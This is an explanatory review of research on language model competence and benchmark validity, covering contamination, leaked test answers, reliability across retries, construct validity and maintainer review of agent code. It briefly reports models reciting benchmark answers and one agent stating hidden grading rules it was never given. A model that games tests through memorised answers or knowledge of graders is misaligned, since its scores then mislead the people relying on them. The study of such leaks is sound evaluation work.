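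In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether five base models with 2 to 8 billion weights use separate mechanisms for formal and functional tasks. They used five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the network receives misleading input. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

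The median overlap was 0.15 between the circuits for two formal tasks and 0.11 between those for a formal and a functional task. If every circuit had 100 connections, two circuits would share about 26 in the first case and 20 in the second. So the models had no single language network like the one in the brain. But when the team used one task's circuit to perform another task, it worked better if both tasks were formal or both were functional. The two kinds of competence therefore seem partly separate in these models. The method works only on tasks that a model already does well, so it can't show whether a lack of separation causes failures.

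The formal half of the argument has become stronger. Lappin describes a 2022 test in which several models did worse than chance on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car". People in such studies had received instructions that the models had not. In a 2024 study, a model with 70 billion weights outperformed people on almost all such structures after being given just two example sentences.

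### Can a model produce what it doesn't understand?

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models can produce expert-looking text without the understanding a person would need to write it. It predicts that a model that writes as well as people will be worse than people at recognising good answers and answering questions about them.

In the first of two designs, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did language tasks from 13 datasets, such as continuing a dialogue or answering a question about a passage. They wrote their own answers and also tried to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of the datasets, paid workers judged at least one model's written answers better than those written by people, but the same model was worse than people at picking the right answer. The gap grew when the wrong options were closer to right. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 picked the right one 100% of the time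 when the others were off topic but only 19% of the time when they were nearly right, while people remained accurate.

The writing and choosing tasks in this comparison aren't equally hard, because any acceptable summary counts as a success in the first, while the second requires the model to detect errors that the researchers selected to be hard to spot. A better test of the paradox would measure how often GPT-4 makes those same errors in its own summaries.

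The second design avoids this problem by asking a model about text it has just written. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, but when asked about the story, it answered that they had sketched only one. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. Nobody measured how well people answer questions about their own writing, so that part of the comparison is an assumption.

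Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haikus incorrectly, so one good question exposes the mistake. If a model can misunderstand concepts in ways that no person does, it could define a haiku perfectly and still write haikus incorrectly, so an exam designed for people would prove little about the model.

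Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when writing an example, and equally often when editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When judging whether an example fit, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The reported failure rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

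In another test, each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept and later judged whether what it had written fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and the reasoning model o3-mini in less than 2%. These percentages are again half the reported scores, which are doubled.

### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their test to people. They judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not make the errors the models made. That judgment is convincing in the case where GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. It is less convincing for game theory, where many students can recite the definition of an equilibrium but can't find one. In the psychology part, the models had to spot biases in Reddit posts, and experts decided which labels were right. People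 who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with some of those labels.

The team did answer one version of this objection, that a definition may be too weak a test of understanding even for a person. They also required a model to apply the concept correctly several times before they counted it as understood. Models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on later questions. The models were therefore erratic, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether they were more erratic than students.

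Other evidence suggests that people and models often struggle with the same things. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares human accuracy on everyday reasoning questions with the confidence of 42 open models. When a model's confidence in its answer was one standard deviation higher, people's accuracy was on average about 5 percentage points higher. Controlling for how common the wording was barely changed this relationship. So people share at least some of the models' errors, although the result doesn't show whether the causes are the same.

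### Rewards that a program can check

Training on checkable answers changes what a model gets credit for. Suppose a reasoning model makes eight attempts to decode the sentence about the owl. A program compares each attempt with the solution and gives a reward of 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the rest, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm then adjusts each attempt's probability in proportion to its reward minus the average:

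correct attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The model can learn a good method without being shown one, because steps that tend to lead to right answers, such as writing out the alphabet or checking the result, become more likely. "Owl" also gets the full reward however odd it sounds, which counters the model's tendency to produce probable text. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, so the method needs tasks that the model can already do some of the time. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests that a shift from pure prediction to rewards of this kind may explain o1's large improvement in performance, though OpenAI has not published the details.

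An essay can't be checked against a correct solution. Developers can have people or a model judge it instead, but training then reinforces whatever the judges like, including their mistakes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) cites research in which training on human ratings amplified the raters' biases.

Rewarding a single right answer can even do harm when readers disagree. Take a sentence pair that 60% of people label entailment, 30% neutral and 10% contradiction. If the model earns a reward for matching one randomly chosen reader, it gets 0.6 on average by always answering "entailment". If it varies its answers in the same proportions as the readers, it gets only

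0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

Training would therefore push the model towards one confident answer. This may partly explain why the reasoning models tested by Ni and colleagues predicted too much agreement on contested items. Developers could avoid this by having the model predict what share of readers would choose each label and rewarding it for coming close to the real shares. A program can check these predictions too, but someone has to collect many labels for every item.

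Experiments fit this account reasonably well. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) describes a game in which players gather evidence and then choose one of four answers. In all eight configurations with extended reasoning, models improved when they had more evidence, by an average of 40 percentage points. This gain was 37 points larger than for models that answered directly and 29 points larger than for models prompted to think step by step. The second comparison suggests that prompting a model to reason is a poor substitute for training it to, though the models with extended reasoning may also have written much more.

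There is less evidence on tasks where the model estimates how likely something is and people's own estimates vary. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), one reasoning model typically gave the same estimate every time it saw an item. But this was at low and medium effort, when it wrote no visible reasoning, so we can't tell from this result how reasoning affects the variety of its answers.

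The study of misapplied concepts offers the best comparison, because DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and the ordinary V3 from the same base model. The table shows error rates, again without the doubling.

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether an example fits | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Write an example | 38% | 39% |
| Edit an example | 36% | 52% |
| Contradicts its own example | 6.5% | 2% |

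Only the last two differences are clearly larger than chance would produce. R1 agreed with itself more often, but it was no better at writing examples and worse at editing them. Training on mathematics and code evidently didn't carry over to tasks about sonnets and psychological biases, at least in early 2025.

### Which explanations have held up?

Recent results have most weakened the claim that these failures are built into the models. In February 2026, Song and colleagues listed abstract reasoning among the "fundamental" failures, which they traced to the models' architecture and training. They based this partly on the 2023 tests by Gendron and colleagues. Nine months later, GPT-6.2, which still produces its answers token by token, scored close to full marks on ARC-AGI-2.

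The distinction between formal and functional competence still usefully describes the models of 2023. Mahowald and colleagues were right that word prediction alone would not be enough, since the large gains in reasoning came with further training. Their suggestion that models would need separate mechanisms has less support, because developers have got these gains largely by training the same kind of network differently. The claim that models produce more than they comprehend is harder to judge. The main experiments used models from 2023 to early 2025, and o3-mini's consistency suggests that training can reduce self-contradiction, at least.

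Models still favor probable text, though less strongly than before. This bias no longer stops them from doing rare tasks, but it is still a good explanation for repetitive writing and for some errors when the correct answer is unusual.

Rewards that a program can check best explain which abilities improved fastest in 2025 and 2026. Models made huge gains in programming, mathematics, grid puzzles and games, while METR found them weaker at tasks that need judgment. Translation is an exception. No program can verify that a translation is good, yet the best models match professional reference translations between widely used languages, for which the training text contains a vast number of good examples. Models should therefore be weakest at tasks where good examples are rare and no program can check the answer.

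Another possible explanation is that the companies that build models put more effort into programming because it is valuable to them, regardless of how easy it is to check. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give copies of one model the same amount of further training, some with checkable rewards and others with human ratings, and compare them on tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check.

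## How far do benchmark results carry over to other questions and to real use?

A benchmark score describes how a model did on one set of questions, but people who read the score usually care about other questions, such as the ones their customers will ask. The model may do worse on those because the test's answers were in its training data, or because it gets the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. The test may also measure something other than the ability they need. They may also run the model in a different harness, and changing the harness moved some scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games by more than 30 points.

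### When the test is in the training data

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so test questions can end up in the training data (contamination). Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and would get a share a of the rest right. Then

score = c + (1 − c) × a

If 40% of a test's questions leaked into the training data and a model answers all of those correctly, its score will overstate how well it does on new questions of the same kind. A weak model that gets 60% of new questions right would score 76% on the test, which is 16 points too high. A strong model that gets 95% of new questions right would score 97%, which is only 2 points too high.

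In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this inflation for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without using AI. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. If a model does worse on the new problems, differences between the two sets are probably not the cause.

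Some models did up to 8% worse. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both sets. Similar scores don't prove that their training data was clean. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models can now solve the problems without the leaked answers. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone.

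More recent evidence of leaks is more direct. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four open base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Base models usually write more questions, but ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the benchmark's next questions, in order and with the official answers. In HumanEval, a programming test, it reproduced the test's misspelling "examble". The team counted a question as leaked only if a model wrote out the whole question and the reference answer when neither was in the prompt.

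The table shows ERNIE's results on three benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the others, is ERNIE's score without the leaked questions divided by the share of questions that did not leak.

| Benchmark | Leaked | Usual score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
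| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | 86% |

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, 9.1% of HumanEval questions had leaked, compared with 0.8% for GSM8K and none for OpenBookQA. Marking leaked questions wrong lowered DeepSeek's average over 20 benchmarks by 1.5 points and ERNIE's by 16.6, which moved ERNIE from first to last of the four models.

That reversal exaggerates the damage, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. It did nearly as well on the questions it did not recite as on those it did. But a model that can recite 80% of a test has probably seen the other 20% too. Recitation is strong evidence of a leak, but measuring how much the leak raised ERNIE's score would require newly written questions.

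Models can also pick up a benchmark during later training. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, the model must harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks, which the instructions didn't mention. A musician might guess similar ranges, so this is weaker evidence than ERNIE's recitations. But the model also stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

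The same team tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code other researchers had slightly changed. Kimi's score fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the changed ones, and DeepSeek's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops of 13 to 16 points are larger than any in the 2024 study of school maths, though some of the changed tasks may simply be harder.

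### A benchmark that rewarded memory

SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and faulty scoring can reinforce each other. It consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model must change the project's code to pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models it examined could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact code change and its line numbers from only a task's identification number.

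OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. A correct fix that used another name would fail the test. Contamination therefore helps most on unfair tasks like this one, because a model that has memorized the official solution will use the required name.

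In February 2026, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

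OpenAI's human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, which leaves 65.9% sound. The broken tasks include 9.4% of the total for which the reviewers most often chose the fault that the tests were too lenient and would pass an incomplete solution. A model that passed every sound task and every task with lenient tests would score 75.3%, which is below the 80.3% score. The best models must therefore have passed some tasks with misleading instructions or unstated requirements, either by guessing what the tests required or by knowing it already. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a repaired version with 642 tasks.

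But suspicious results don't always come from contamination. An earlier study found that models were much better at naming the file containing a bug when the bug came from SWE-bench Verified. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that people had selected those bug reports for clarity, which also makes the right file easier to find. Its own audit found that leaks could have affected many benchmark results, but confirmed fewer actual cases.

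### Right once or right every time

A model that is right 90% of the time on a single try will get five tries in a row right with a probability of

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

if the tries are independent. Its chance of being right at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. A user who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest will be very happy with this model. A company that sends the answers straight to customers won't be.

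But tries are often not independent. The same 90% could come from a model that always gets 90 of 100 questions right and always fails the other 10. If each question is asked five times, the model still gets all five answers right on 90% of the questions. The user learns nothing new by repeating a question, but can learn which kinds of question to avoid.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the reliability of current models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

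The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which makes 16 right answers out of 16. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

For c = 5 this is 5/15, or one third. The team multiplies the four results in a group, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts the group's score from 1 to one third.

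The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged only 86% on the strict score. The last column of the table shows what the strict score would be if every try had the same, independent chance of success.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
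| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

All four models' errors cluster on certain questions, so the models are far more consistent than they would be if each try were independent. Astra is the clearest case, with its score rising only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it gets four tries instead of one, so it nearly always fails the same few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

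Most of the errors involved images. The team used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to misperceiving a picture. A second model gave almost the same figure. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. More reasoning barely helps with these. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a detail that the team had changed and answered a familiar version of the question, such as a well-known riddle, which reflects the known tendency of language models to favour probable text.

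People don't get full marks on the exam, despite what its title suggests. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the 136 questions they tried, a lower score than the best models got on a single try. The team had already dropped every question that fewer than three of four people could solve. Nobody measured how often a person gets 16 out of 16. If errors were independent at that rate, a person would do so about 21% of the time, though people's errors probably cluster too.

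The selection also put the models at a disadvantage, because the team used only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed at least once. The error rates therefore don't apply to everyday requests. Most of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the comparison among them is fairer than the comparison with people.

### The same problem in other words

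In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of one spatial puzzle but had little trouble with the other three versions. Jiang and Zhai (2026) studied this kind of sensitivity in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a rule so simple that differences between versions should not matter. Each puzzle describes a queue through shuffled statements about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version rewrites some statements the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them again. The queues had between 4 and 1,024 people.

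On puzzles with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right, but it got both the original and rewritten versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs. Average scores can hide this inconsistency. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original puzzles and 72% on the rewritten ones, but it got only one version right in a third of the pairs.

Changing the wording also changed which model scored higher. When "left of" and "right of" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's average on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, while Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1's score fell partly because, with the new wording, it answered "yes" to 78% of questions when the right answer to half of them was "no".

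These models had reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got more than 99% of both the original and the rewritten puzzles right for queues of up to 1,024 people. For queues of 2,048, it got 94% of the original puzzles right but only 65% of the rewritten ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these longer puzzles, so the drop may not be due to length. They had no human baseline, and few people would keep track of 2,047 statements about a queue without making a mistake.

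The puzzles also test logic less than they seem to. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement that mentions either end of the queue gives the answer. A failure could mean that the model missed or misread that statement, which is no less of a problem than faulty logic for a user with a long contract.

Training can reduce this sensitivity to wording. Jiang and Zhai rewarded a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for answering correctly and for giving consistent answers across versions of a question. Its score on front-and-behind puzzles rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, although the training didn't include that wording. Fine-tuning on correct answers about other relations left the score at about 56%, but the two methods used different data and amounts of computing, so this isn't a fair comparison. On queues of 256 or more, the rewarded model's two answers still agreed no more often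 than chance.

### Other languages

Translating a question is a larger change than rewording it. In 2023, Chang and colleagues listed languages with non-Latin scripts and languages with little training text among the areas where models fail. Kanojia and colleagues analysed translation ratings that suggest the amount of training text now matters more than the script. The best translations into Estonian and Icelandic, which use the Latin alphabet, scored at least 10 points lower than the best into Simplified Chinese, though stricter raters may explain part of the gap.

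Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models' moral reasoning varied with the language of the question, so the problem extends beyond grammar and vocabulary. A company that plans to use a model in Estonian should therefore test it in Estonian on the actual task, since good translation doesn't guarantee the same judgments.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

A clean, reliable score is still misleading if the test measures the wrong thing (a problem of construct validity). The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that developers often use to test models, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score would not predict how a model handles the large, awkward numbers common in accounts and engineering.

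The example comes from Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*. They had 29 experts review the construct validity of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, nearly all published between 2020 and 2024. The main faults were:

- Definitions: 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, almost half used a definition that other researchers dispute.
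- Tasks: fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get.
- Comparisons: only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and only about a third had a human baseline.
- Justification: 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately with the first, so these percentages are approximate. The review also left out tests that companies publish on their own websites, which often make the headlines.

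Some of these faults would be easy to fix. A paper can report margins of error without collecting new data, for example. Fixing others involves a trade-off. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score but unlike most of what people do at work, while realistic tasks need human experts or a model to judge the answers, which brings all the problems of judging writing. A test that requires answers in a strict format, as 21% of these benchmarks did, also measures how well a model follows formatting rules. This made some 2023 models look worse at inference than they were.

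### Does one score predict another?

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. If the two kinds of test measured separate abilities, the reasoning tests should have matched each other more closely. Of the four groups of capability tests, only the summarisation tests matched each other more closely than they matched tests in other groups.

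They also looked at single questions, using a formula from educational testing:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty −1 and a 12% chance for one of difficulty 3. The team took pairs of benchmarks and hid a fifth of the results. They predicted the hidden results both with a single ability per model across the two benchmarks and with a separate ability for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that the formula gives a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one.

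Modelling separate abilities improved this measure by only 0.011 when a reasoning test was paired with a knowledge test, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning tests. So knowing that one test was about reasoning and the other about knowledge did not help. The method can detect a difference when there is one, since the gain was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of not refusing harmless ones.

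A single general ability therefore predicts a lot, but partly because the 53 models were so varied. The open ones ranged from half a billion to 685 billion weights. Among children aged 5 to 15, reading and running speed go together because both improve with age, but among 15-year-olds, reading ability is a poor predictor of running speed. Similarly, general ability helps a buyer narrow the field to the three best models, but choosing between those three depends on their other differences.

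Benchmark results can also fail to carry over when the new task is unlike the old ones. Two models did well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but very badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. If developers trained heavily on grid puzzles, that would help explain the gap.

Desai and colleagues analysed reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings of models about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests in which a model judged free answers formed a separate group. A multiple-choice score is therefore a doubtful guide to how a model will do when it has to write the answer itself.

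Some tests seem to measure something other than what they were designed to measure. In one question from BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy resemble rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its logic, without making it less biased.

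Another approach is to rate how strongly each question demands particular abilities, such as reading, arithmetic and counting objects in a picture. Researchers then work out how quickly a model's success rate falls as each demand rises, and use this to predict how it will do on a new question with known demands. ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") applies this method to tasks that a model has not yet tried. Bean and colleagues recommend similar ratings for GSM8K, whose problems mix reading comprehension with logic.

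For Gemini 4 Carbon, such a profile should clearly do better than a single ability score. Its strict scores in *Humanity's First Exam* were 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 69.9% on vision, so a single score would be too low for the first or too high for the second. But a profile can only use demands that somebody thought to rate, so it would not have predicted failure on a bug report whose hidden test required a function name the report didn't mention.

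### From passing tests to accepted work

Software is a good field for comparing benchmarks with real work because project maintainers decide which changes to accept. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Nearly all the changes had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

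The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR measured this inconsistency by also showing them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the benchmark.

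Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others failed to fix the bug or broke something else in the program, and the automatic tests had missed these failures. So the benchmark's tests are too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others, and there is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems with code quality. But all the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the models may have memorized some of the official solutions. If so, maintainers would approve fewer of their changes on new bugs.

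It is less clear whether real usefulness grows more slowly than benchmark scores. The approval rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference was only weakly significant and shrank when METR counted only models that led the field when released. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

An earlier METR study, which measured the effect on people's work directly, found that in early 2025 experienced open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems on their own. The later result makes this a little less surprising, because if maintainers would reject half of the changes that pass, a developer has to check every one, and correcting someone else's nearly finished code can take longer than writing it.
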